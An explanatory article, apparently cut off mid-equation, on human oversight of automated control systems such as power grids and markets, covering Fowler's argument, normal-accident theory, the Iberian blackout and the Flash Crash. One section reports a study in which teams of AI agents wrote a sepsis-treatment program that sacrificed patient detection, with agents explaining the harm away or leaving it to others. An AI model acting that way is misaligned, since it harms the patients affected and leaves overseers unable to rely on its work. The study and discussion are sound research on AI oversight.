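# Human oversight of large-scale automated control programs, and when people must perceive the situation for themselves

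## What is a large-scale control program, and why is it said to need human oversight?

A large-scale control program is software that joins many automated components to run one large system, such as a power grid, a transport fleet or a market. Engineers have built such programs for decades and are now adding machine learning and AI agents to them. People disagree about how closely humans need to watch the resulting programs and whether some situations require a person to see what is happening for themselves.

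### From the wire to the control room

On a hot afternoon, air conditioners raise the current in a transmission line outside a city. At the substation at the end of the line, a sensor scales that current down to a small signal for electronics. A local controller called a protective relay compares the signal with a fixed setting and opens a circuit breaker when the reading matches a short circuit. The relay and breaker together take about a tenth of a second, and nobody approves the action. Other local controllers have similarly narrow jobs. At a power station, for instance, a governor adjusts the turbine's steam supply as the grid's frequency drifts. Operational technology is the general name for these computers and devices that sense and move physical equipment.

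Every few seconds the substation also sends the same reading up to the supervisory control and data acquisition system, or SCADA, which collects voltages, frequencies and power flows from the whole region. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, likens SCADA to a central nervous system. Because some readings arrive late, slightly wrong or not at all, another program performs state estimation, which calculates the most likely condition of the whole grid from the available measurements. Other programs use that estimate to compute what would happen if a given line failed, or which generators should run harder, and they send some commands back down automatically.

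The control room is at the top. Operators there see the grid's estimated state on their screens, talk by telephone to power stations and neighbouring grids, and give the orders that are not automated. Darius and colleagues call these operators the backbone of the grid's present operation.

The grid's control program is the whole connected system between the wire and the operator's screen. While a relay depends on one line, a command from the top of the control program depends on thousands of readings, an estimate made from them, and the assumption that the software's map of lines and breakers is accurate. Other large control programs have the same structure. In a driverless taxi fleet, the sensors are cameras and the commands are routes, and in an automated market, the readings are prices and the commands are orders to buy and sell.

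### Where AI now sits in the layers

AI has entered the grid mostly near the top, where people forecast, plan and interpret. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives operators recommendations at critical moments. Utilities also use AI to decide which equipment to maintain first, as Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. Uneven results and results that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what such a system had read, what it had done, or why. This already makes oversight difficult, because it is hard for people to correct a process they cannot retrace.

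A single disturbance can set off so many alarms that operators struggle to see which one matters, and language models are being used to help. EPRI (2026), the research institute of the American electricity industry, presents a tool named aLLarMa that answers plain-language questions about live and archived alarms and explains what it finds. Choi's *Control Room of the Future*, a set of slides from a US national laboratory, shows a similar tool that runs on the utility's own premises. In Choi's slides, AI's role is to guide the operator in real time and take over repetitive work.

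AI agents are language models that plan a task and call on other software to carry it out. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift in power systems from models that only forecast or optimise to agents that coordinate work in many steps. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), several agents run a transmission company's technical studies, and a person validates the work at checkpoints. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), a language model directs a simulated copy of the grid to support operators' decisions in the control room. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission also funds AI tools for grid operations and real-time operator support, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

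Designers have reason to keep language models away from arithmetic, because a model can produce a convincing dispatch schedule that breaks the laws of electricity. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, therefore split the work. The language model interprets the request and picks the tools, a conventional solver computes the numbers, and a separate check compares the answer with physical and operating limits before anyone sees it. If the check fails, the system retries a limited number of times and then reports failure. In a test on charging electric cars, this arrangement matched the optimal schedule, while a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much demand unmet. In a harder test, an agent handled 39 cases in which the loss of equipment pushed a grid outside its limits. It fully repaired 17 and cut the total number of violations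 by 52.3%, which makes it useful to an engineer but not reliable enough to replace one.

Agents that run the grid itself are still largely hypothetical. Darius and colleagues assume, for their analysis, an agent that detects an overload and starts shifting generation to relieve it, and others that trade power across borders. But the trend towards such agents worries people who study infrastructure. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer chances for anyone to intervene in real time or reverse course.

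### Fowler's claim

Thomas B. Fowler, an engineer and former professor who has advised government agencies, wrote a series of articles on AI for the website CatholicCulture.org. The first, *AI, its capabilities and threats* (2024), divides AI into six kinds: robots, pattern recognition by neural networks, generative AI such as ChatGPT, programs that manipulate mathematical symbols, autonomous cars and similar machines, and large-scale control programs. In the last, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Fowler assesses each kind. He considers control programs that combine some of the other five "dangerous if implemented without some type of human oversight", or if anyone relies on them where a person must perceive reality directly.

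The "or" separates two conditions. The first concerns how people set a program up, and they can meet it by adding oversight. The second concerns the situation, and read literally it implies that the program is dangerous there even with someone watching. Fowler gives no test for recognising such situations, and without one the claim cannot guide anybody.

*The Real Dangers of AI*, a chapter of a book that Fowler published in 2025, predicts that any large-scale control "will ultimately fail" unless human scientists and engineers monitor it, because they will know what to do when an unusual event makes the system unstable. This is stronger than the earlier claim that such control is "dangerous" without "some type of human oversight". The prediction has no date, so a program that runs well for twenty years would not refute it.

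The verdict rests on a list of dangers, which is longer in the book than it was in 2024. Several of these dangers can arise without an attacker. A program can meet a situation its designers didn't foresee, such as a combination of heat, fire and failed equipment that its training data and rules don't cover. It can contain a bug that nobody finds until it causes a failure. Its components can also interact in ways that make the whole system unstable, even though each works as intended. Darius and colleagues describe an example from electricity trading in which an optimistic forecast leads some trading programs to buy, which raises the price, and other programs then buy because the price is rising.

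A hacker can also break into the software and make it malfunction. Fowler's book describes a subtler attack, in which the intruder makes the sensors report false data, so that a sound program responds correctly to events that are not happening. Darius and colleagues warn that such data can cause wrong decisions in a grid's control centre and start a cascade, a failure in which each automatic response triggers the next.

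Two other additions concern users, who may take a program's output as accurate when it is biased or false, or act on its recommendations without proper scrutiny. Both are odd reasons to call for human oversight, because these failures happen even with a human present.

Perhaps the most important danger, according to Fowler, is that AI systems may cost more than the value they add. A malfunction that blacks out a large part of a country could wipe out years of savings from automation. In a hypothetical region where automation saves $200 million a year and one catastrophic malfunction costs $10 billion, the savings exceed the losses only if such malfunctions happen less than once every fifty years. That frequency is hard to know for a new kind of controller, which has no fifty-year record. Oversight also costs money, and it is worth the cost only if it makes disasters rarer or smaller.

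In *AI Doesn't Know What It's Doing*, an essay for the magazine First Things, Fowler concludes from these dangers that AI systems will always need people in their decision loops to supply a "connection to reality". But almost every danger on the list would apply to ordinary software too, and the list shows only that programs need some safeguard. The case for using people as that safeguard also depends on people noticing these failures, and noticing them in time to act. Both are claims about human performance that can be tested against evidence.

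### Why societies build such systems at all

Fowler's reason for not switching the programs off is based on an account of growing social complexity, or "complexification". The account draws on Joseph Tainter, who studies how complex societies rise and collapse and treats complexity as a way of solving problems. For example, a society that has to fight sets up a warrior class, and then it needs other people to grow the warriors' food. Each solution adds specialists and organisation, which use resources and also have to be managed.

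Much of that cost brings no improvement. In *The Real Dangers of AI*, Fowler calls this the complexification penalty and explains it with farmland. People farm the best land first. As the population grows, they move on to poorer land, which needs irrigation, fertiliser and more skill to produce the same amount of food per person. Technology has so far raised output faster than the penalty has grown. Fowler fears that at some point it will stop doing so, and that a society will then spend more and more on holding itself together while living standards fall.

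In the power grid, for example, rooftop solar panels, home batteries and electric cars have turned customers into small producers, and coordinating them takes more work than delivering power one way from a few large power stations. AI can help with that work, but AI data centres also increase the demand for power, and utilities turn to AI to manage the increase. Pendleton and colleagues likewise observe that infrastructure in general increasingly depends on AI, while AI depends on infrastructure for electricity, water and telecommunications.

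Fowler's dilemma is therefore that society needs AI-type systems to sustain its complexity, but also needs to be sure that any system it entrusts with control is safe and open to effective human oversight. This is persuasive even if one doesn't accept the whole theory of complexity. For example, a utility that relies on software because the grid outgrew manual control cannot simply go back to manual control when the software fails.

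### Two ways to read the claim

Fowler's warning mixes two arguments that lead to different places.

On the engineering reading, present programs have incomplete models, and people supply the missing information. Suppose a crew has taken a power line out of service for repairs and nobody has updated the database. The software then plans as if the line were still in service, while an operator who has spoken to the crew knows it is out. Fowler's mention of bugs, hackers and unforeseen situations fits this reading well, and one can accept it without a theory of mind.

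Manheim and Homewood (2025) state in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that automatic limits suffice without human oversight only where designers can write down all the relevant systems and all the scenarios in which the limits must hold. Designers routinely do this for a fuel injector pump, which works too fast for any human to supervise, and they can nearly do it for a protective relay. They cannot do it for a whole region in a heat wave, because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

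On the engineering reading, the need for people varies by task and shrinks as sensors and models improve. Sometimes a machine can fill the gap, as the solver and the automatic check do in the design by Rojas and colleagues. But that check only compares an answer with the model of the grid, so it cannot detect that the model has the wrong lines in it. If it does, the solver's answer can pass the check and still be wrong for the actual grid. Someone or something has to compare the model with the grid itself, and the engineering reading leaves open whether that must be a person.

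On the philosophical reading, no improvement will end the need for people, because no program can ever perceive reality. Fowler expects such perception to stay "forever out of reach". To explain the idea, Fowler's first article uses a self-driving car, whose computer detects shapes and movements and selects a response to them but never perceives the shapes as real people. The limit is supposed to come from how such systems are built, not from the speed of the hardware. The claim rests on a theory of knowledge that sets human perception against the philosophy of David Hume.

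The philosophical reading does not link perceiving something as real to responding to it correctly. A thermostat keeps a house warm without perceiving the cold as real. Running a grid through a crisis may be different in kind from running a boiler, but that needs an argument about the task, which a theory of perception does not provide by itself. Fowler also attaches forecasts to the theory, including that autonomous cars will never succeed except in limited environments, and these can be checked against the record.

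In practice, the two readings differ on when an operator may leave. An engineer could agree to remove the operator once a program had handled the same events better, including rare ones, while someone who holds the philosophical view could not agree to it on any track record. The engineering reading is stricter about the operator, however, because it justifies having a person in the control room only if that person has, or can get, information that the software lacks. An operator who sees only the software's own screens has little such information, however well he or she perceives reality.

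### Oversight, control and the place of the person

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, terms that writers on AI often use interchangeably. Control is operational and acts before or during an event to prevent a failure, as the setting on a relay does. Oversight belongs to policy and governance, or comes after the event, as with an inquiry into a blackout. It works mainly by detecting failures, repairing the damage and giving people reasons to do better. They also recognise an active kind of oversight, in which a person monitors the system as it runs and steps in. Oversight meant to prevent harm needs a control to act through, because an operator who sees trouble coming but has no switch to throw can't prevent it.

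Human oversight of a running grid has to include that switch. Human oversight means that people monitor an automated system and have the knowledge and power to correct or stop it. They can do this from three positions.

| Position | What it means | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The system cannot take a given action until a person approves it | Software proposes cutting power to a district, and no breaker opens until an operator agrees |
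| Human on the loop | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene | Software adjusts generators every few seconds, and an operator can suspend it |
| Human in command | People set the goals, limits and escalation rules within which the system acts | Engineers decide which lines the software may switch and when it must call an operator |

None of these titles guarantees much oversight. Manheim and Homewood point out that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision gives an automated process only "a veneer of human oversight". They insist that every arrangement include somebody who can detect that the system has failed.

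Fowler's phrase "some type of human oversight" covers all three positions, and the position varies across the writings. Fowler calls for people "in the loop" in the first article, while the engineers in the later book who monitor a system for unusual events are on the loop. The difference is large on a power grid. An operator can approve a planned power cut to a district, because there may be minutes to spare. Nobody can approve a protective relay's work, or usefully watch it, because the breaker opens before the alarm reaches the screen. Human involvement with the relay ends once an engineer has chosen its setting.

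## Why can a system built from working parts fail as a whole, and can people step in quickly enough?

A protective relay works correctly when it disconnects an overloaded line, even if the current then shifts to the next line and overloads that one too. In *The Real Dangers of AI*, Fowler relies on scientists and engineers to deal with this kind of instability. Whether they can do so depends on how the instability arises and how much time they have to respond.

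### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow opened *Normal Accidents* (1984) with someone who misses a job interview. The car keys are inside the locked flat, a friend has the spare set, the neighbour's car won't start, and a labour dispute has stopped the buses. No taxi is free, because everyone who normally takes the bus wants one. Each mishap is ordinary and seems to have a backup. But the dispute makes both the bus and the taxi unavailable, so they are not independent backups.

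Perrow used the term "complex interaction" for parts affecting one another in ways that the designers did not plan and that the people in charge cannot see or quickly understand. On an assembly line, by contrast, a stoppage at one station halts the next, and everybody can see why. Perrow's other condition for system-wide failure is tight coupling, where trouble spreads at once because the process has no slack and cannot be delayed, as in a runaway chemical reaction. A university has many complex interactions but is loosely coupled, so a problem with the timetable can wait a few days.

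Perrow argued that accidents are normal in a system whose parts can interact in unexpected ways and whose processes can't wait. He called them normal because they come from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent. Better parts and more careful staff make them rarer but cannot rule them out. Safety devices help less than expected because each is another part that can interact with the rest. Operators need freedom to investigate and improvise when an event is puzzling, but they need drilled responses when the process can't wait. Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide both at once. If he is right, overseers have little time to think during the events that need the most thought.

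In 1984 Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly simple in their interactions. They may since have moved towards the dangerous combination of tight coupling and complex interactions. In the talk *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026), a power engineer at Imperial College London, describes how software-controlled inverters are replacing heavy spinning generators, whose behaviour follows from physics. Inverters connect solar panels, wind turbines and batteries to the grid, and engineers do not yet fully understand how thousands of them affect one another.

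The main objection to Perrow is that some organisations of this kind run safely for decades. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. On a carrier, young crews with high turnover launch and land jets at short intervals on a crowded deck, but serious accidents are rare. The researchers found that several people watch each operation, that even a junior sailor can stop a landing, and that when the pace rises, authority passes to whoever knows most. The crew therefore switches between drill and improvisation, which Perrow had thought nearly impossible.

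Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that a clean safety record can owe a lot to luck. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear war, but its archives recorded a series of close calls, some of them caused by safety measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear for a saboteur and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

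The engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues also reply to Perrow in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), pointing out that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling. Controllers keep aircraft miles apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier can likewise stop flying in bad weather. This reply is persuasive, and it turns Perrow's theory into useful advice about building in slack. The theory is weaker as a prediction, because Perrow gave no way to measure coupling and anyone can call a system tightly coupled after it has failed.

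### Leveson's account: control without a broken part

Leveson's theory, set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), starts from accidents in which no part failed. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. According to the most likely explanation, its legs, sensors and software all behaved as their designers expected. The landing legs jolted as they unfolded, and the sensors registered the jolt as a touchdown. The software then shut off the engines, as its specification required after a touchdown, while the craft was still about 40 metres up.

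Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A system stays safe as long as something enforces its safety constraints, such as "the engines stay on until the craft is on the ground". A program, an operator, a manager or a regulator may enforce them, and each acts on a process model, a picture of the system's current state and behaviour. A controller can go wrong in four ways: by not giving a necessary command, by giving a harmful one, by giving the right one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.

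Reliability and safety are therefore different properties. A reliable part does the same thing every time, but whether that is safe depends on what the other parts are doing, so testing each part alone will not find the problem. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power altogether. Leveson is more hopeful because engineers who can state a constraint can also design something to enforce it, although it is difficult to think of the constraint before the accident.

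### Two controllers that each work

Suppose the voltage at a substation is one unit too high. A controller measures the deviation and corrects it by 1.2 times its size, which overshoots and leaves a deviation of −0.2. The next two corrections leave 0.04 and then −0.008. An engineer who tests this controller will find that it works well.

Now suppose somebody installs a second, identical controller, and neither controller has information about the other. Both read a deviation of 1 and subtract 1.2, which leaves −1.4.

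| Reading | One controller | Two controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 correction | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| After 2 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| After 3 | −0.008 | −2.74 |
| After 4 | 0.0016 | 3.84 |

If the total correction is expressed as a multiple of the deviation, each round multiplies the deviation by 1 minus that number. With one controller, the factor is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the deviation shrinks. With two, it is 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so the deviation grows and changes sign each round. The deviation shrinks only if the total correction is between 0 and 2. That limit is a safety constraint in Leveson's sense, but neither controller enforces it because it applies to their combined correction. If each controller halved its correction to 0.6, the pair would behave like a single controller with a correction of 1.2.

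The speed of the deviation matters as much as its direction. If the two controllers act once a second, the deviation is ten times its original size after seven seconds and about 24,000 times after thirty. If they act once an hour, the tenfold growth takes seven hours, which gives an engineer about a working day to find the second controller and switch it off.

### Teams of AI agents

Two controllers can fail by both doing the same job, while AI agents that divide up a job can fail because each leaves the safety of the whole to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model, for each of five of Anthropic's Claude models.

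In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of the cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

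The single agent wrote the whole program. In the team, a manager agent split the work into eight modules and gave each to a different coding agent, and the coding agents could not talk to one another. The researchers ran most versions about thirty times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the other two models.

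Greater capability did not always make things worse. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Nobody could have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the same model working alone, or even from the team's behaviour on another task.

To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own modules, and some explained the harm away or left it to others. Across the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but the gap fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted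 for these three behaviours. The researchers call the mechanism diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

Group chat and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write safety requirements for the whole system and to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any module. Together, these measures raised the team's score on the sepsis task by 32 points, while the lead alone raised it by 26. The written requirements alone helped less, and apparently they worked by making each coder more cautious rather than by getting anyone to test the whole system.

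The experiment has limits. It used only Claude models, the goals were impossible by design, and the agents were writing software rather than running a plant. The safety lead was also an AI agent, so the results support putting someone in charge of the whole system but don't show that this has to be a human.

### The Iberian blackout, step by step

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel found that many interacting factors caused the blackout, which was the first in Europe in which voltage rose out of control.

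Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment connected to it. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one supplies it, so the voltage tends to rise when less power flows. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so somebody has to control the voltage near the problem.

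Spain's means of holding the voltage down were weak that day. Conventional power stations adjust their reactive power automatically, but only ten were doing so, few of them in the south-west, where much of the generation was. Spanish rules required these stations to match a reference value at least 75% of the time. Some did not and were not penalised, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing for journalists. Wind and solar farms ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. The grid also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but operators had to switch them by hand.

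The safety margin was thin too. Spain allowed its main transmission grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while the usual European limit is 420. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, and that some owners had set their equipment to disconnect at lower voltages.

At 12:03 the voltage and frequency began to swing about six times every ten seconds. Investigators traced these oscillations to the controls of a solar plant. A slower swing between Iberia and eastern Europe followed at 12:19. Operators followed a protocol agreed by the Spanish and French grid companies. They reconnected transmission lines, cut exports to France and changed the settings of a direct-current link between the two countries. They also disconnected some reactors because the voltage had dipped during the swings. The oscillations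 died down, but the voltage rose because fewer reactors and more lines were connected, and the lines were lightly loaded. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) counts ten reconnected lines and *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) counts eleven, and both conclude that reconnecting them made the overvoltage worse.

The voltage was still within its limits at 12:32. The rest took less than a minute and a half.

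| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts and so absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of overvoltage, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, a further 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, a further 928 megawatts |
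| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the collapse is complete |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage for its neighbours, and some of them disconnected in turn. According to *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), which cites the panel's report, the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. Its protection responded to the voltage on its own side, which operators do not normally see, although the transmission grid beside it was at only 417.9 kilovolts, well below the Spanish limit.

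Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but it made matters worse. It disconnects customers when the frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of power. Disconnecting them also reduced the load on the lines, which pushed the voltage up further.

Some details will stay uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's warnings that several plant owners had no fault records and that the exact order of some disconnections could not be established because clocks were not synchronised well enough.

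The blackout was only partly a case of working parts failing as a whole. The load shedding, the fixed-power-factor plants and the operators all followed their rules, but some protection settings and some conventional power stations did not. Leveson's account still fits the blackout better than a search for the broken part. The constraint was that the voltage must stay below the level at which generators disconnect, and nobody had assigned anything fast enough to enforce it.

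People had chances to act earlier in the day. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, including six on a single reactor within three hours. The computer tools that forecast the effects of such actions typically refresh only every five to fifteen minutes, so operators who switch faster than that can move the grid into a dangerous state without knowing it. But recorded phone calls show that operators knew the south had too few generators able to control voltage, and that they mentioned the market's cost ranking of power stations as an obstacle to bringing in more. EPRI also asks why nobody started hydroelectric plants, which can respond quickly. Iberdrola and Endesa, power companies with a stake in who is blamed, paid for the review, but the recordings are evidence in their own right. The operators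 understood an important part of the problem, but either lacked the authority to fix it or thought they lacked it.

### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

The US stock market had a similar spiral on 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the federal agencies that supervise securities and futures markets, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

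Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Linking sales to volume seems cautious, since a busy market can normally absorb more sales.

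But volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The rising volume made the fund's program sell faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the E-Mini fell by more than 5%, and buy orders shrank to less than 1% of that morning's level.

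At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed the safeguard to pause the market when the next trades would cause an excessive jump in price. During the pause, some of the pressure to sell eased and new buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Individual shares had no such protection, and the market suffered when many firms stopped trading at once, though each had a good reason to. Many firms' systems shut themselves off when prices moved too far, and staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. While they checked, buyers were scarce, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed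 by over 60% from those of a few minutes earlier.

The role of the fund's order is disputed. The Chicago exchange objected that the order made up only a small part of the day's trading, and a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he intended to cancel. The evidence is stronger for the feedback and the effect of the pause than for any one trigger.

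Regulators have since extended automatic pauses, known as circuit breakers, to individual shares. For most large companies, trades in normal hours must stay within 5% of the average price over the past five minutes, with wider bands near the close. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Other circuit breakers cover the whole market. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two do not apply after 3:25 p.m. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

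### How long a person needs

To stop a failure, a person has to notice it, work out what is happening, choose an action and carry it out, and the action has to take effect before the damage becomes irreversible.

| Process or task | Time |
|---|---|
| A relay and breaker clear a short circuit | About 0.1 seconds |
| Iberia: from the first large disconnection to the loss of synchronism | 22 seconds |
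| Iberia: from the start of the final voltage rise to complete collapse | 84 seconds |
| Flash Crash: from the start of the steepest fall to the pause | About 4.5 minutes |
| Grid analysis tools produce a new assessment | 5 to 15 minutes |
| North American operators must correct a breach of the most critical grid limits | Up to 30 minutes |

The last figure is an allowance in the rules, not a measurement of how fast people work. German nuclear safety standards make a similar allowance by requiring plants to manage without operator action for the first thirty minutes of an accident. People can be much faster when they already know what to do. For example, someone trained to press an emergency stop at a particular alarm can do so within seconds.

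Diagnosis is the slow part of intervening. In Spain, an operator who saw the Granada transformer disconnect had 22 seconds to recognise a voltage cascade, reject the usual remedies for lost generation, and choose and connect reactors. About 58% of the reactor capacity was already connected at 12:32, and connecting the rest would have required decisions and manual switching. Albustami and Taha report the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds and that only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage. The 2003 North American blackout, by contrast, built up over about an hour before its fast phase, so people had a real chance to intervene.

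During the Flash Crash, people had a few minutes, enough to press a stop button but hardly enough to understand what was happening. The SEC and CFTC staff took almost five months to publish their explanation, and the European panel took eleven months, with data that nobody in a control room had at the time.

This is a serious problem for Fowler's remedy, because understanding an unusual event is the slowest part of how people respond to it. When a machine can respond instead, it is usually because someone has already understood the event and written down what to do. Continuous monitoring cannot stop the fast collapse, but it can still catch the slow build-up beforehand, as it might have done in Spain that morning.

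### Limits and pauses set beforehand

If a process can become irreversible before a person can respond, people can oversee it only by deciding in advance what it may do, or by making it stop and wait for them. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI in infrastructure. They accept full automation where humans are physically too slow, as in preventing an electrical cascade, if engineers have built in safety limits and a fallback. They put humans in command during a crisis, and in the loop for slower decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service.

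If neither of the two controllers from earlier may correct by more than 0.5 at a time, a deviation of 0.3 becomes −0.42, then 0.58, and then keeps swinging between −0.42 and 0.58. The limit stops the deviation from growing, so an engineer can take an afternoon to find the cause of the fault, which is still there. People can set this limit without knowing about the second controller.

The European panel's recommendations after the blackout address the control room's slowness partly through more automation, within margins that people choose. The experts want reactors to be switched automatically, wind and solar plants to respond to voltage, and generators' protection settings to be checked. They also want a Spanish voltage limit of 420 kilovolts, which would leave more room before generators disconnect.

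Engineers can also check for dangerous states in advance. Albustami and Taha built a program that calculates whether a possible next event, such as switching a line, would push the voltage at any generator above its disconnection setting before other controls could respond. In simulations, including one of a large grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the program flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the period it examined. It requires the generators' settings, or at least bounds on them, and in Spain many of those settings were wrong or unavailable.

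Pauses in trading can help in two ways. The five-second pause in Chicago helped by interrupting the feedback between the trading programs, though it was far too short for anyone to investigate. The 15-minute halts give people time to check the news, talk to one another and decide what a share is worth. A power grid can't be paused, because customers use electricity continuously. The closest equivalents are disconnecting some customers or splitting the grid into separate areas, and both do harm.

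A limit also reflects its designers' assumptions about what will go wrong. Spain's load shedding was designed for a shortage of power, so it made an overvoltage worse. The new trading pauses for individual shares also caused problems on 24 August 2015. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to price funds that held paused shares, so they were slower to step in and buy.

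China's experience was worse. In January 2016 its regulators introduced a rule that halted trading across the market for 15 minutes after a fall of 5%, and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. The thresholds were so close together that investors had reason to sell before the market shut. On 7 January trading lasted less than half an hour in total. The regulators suspended the rule that evening, four trading days after it came into force.

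## How does a control program come to hold a false picture of the world?

In the Iberian blackout, every reading on the Spanish operators' screens could be accurate without showing that the Granada transformer was about to disconnect, because the screens did not normally show the voltage that triggered its protection. Every controller has this limitation, because it can act only on its picture of the system.

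### Why every controller acts on a model

This picture is Leveson's process model, and a thermostat has about the simplest one possible. The thermostat's model consists of one fact about the present (the temperature at the sensor) and one assumption about behaviour (running the heating will raise that temperature). If a reading lamp warms the sensor, the thermostat keeps the heating off while the rest of the house gets cold. The thermostat is working, and its reading is accurate for the spot where the sensor hangs.

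A power grid's process model has the same two parts on a larger scale. One part describes the present voltages and flows, and which breakers are open. The other describes how the grid behaves, such as how much of a line's flow will move to its neighbour if the line disconnects.

Better sensors make a controller's model more accurate but can't replace the model. Sensors cover only some of the equipment, and some of the most important quantities have no meter, such as how much more load a region can take before its voltage collapses. The controller also has to choose commands based on their future effects, which no sensor can measure.

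A control program's process model can go wrong because its designers left something out, or because the readings that should update it are missing, late or false. The program can also record that a command took effect when it didn't. Human operators' models go wrong in the same ways when all their information comes through the same instruments.

### How software estimates the state of a grid

Grid software does not simply copy its readings into the model. It performs state estimation, a method that Fred Schweppe and colleagues at MIT adapted to power grids around 1970. The method starts from one equation:

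z = Hx + e

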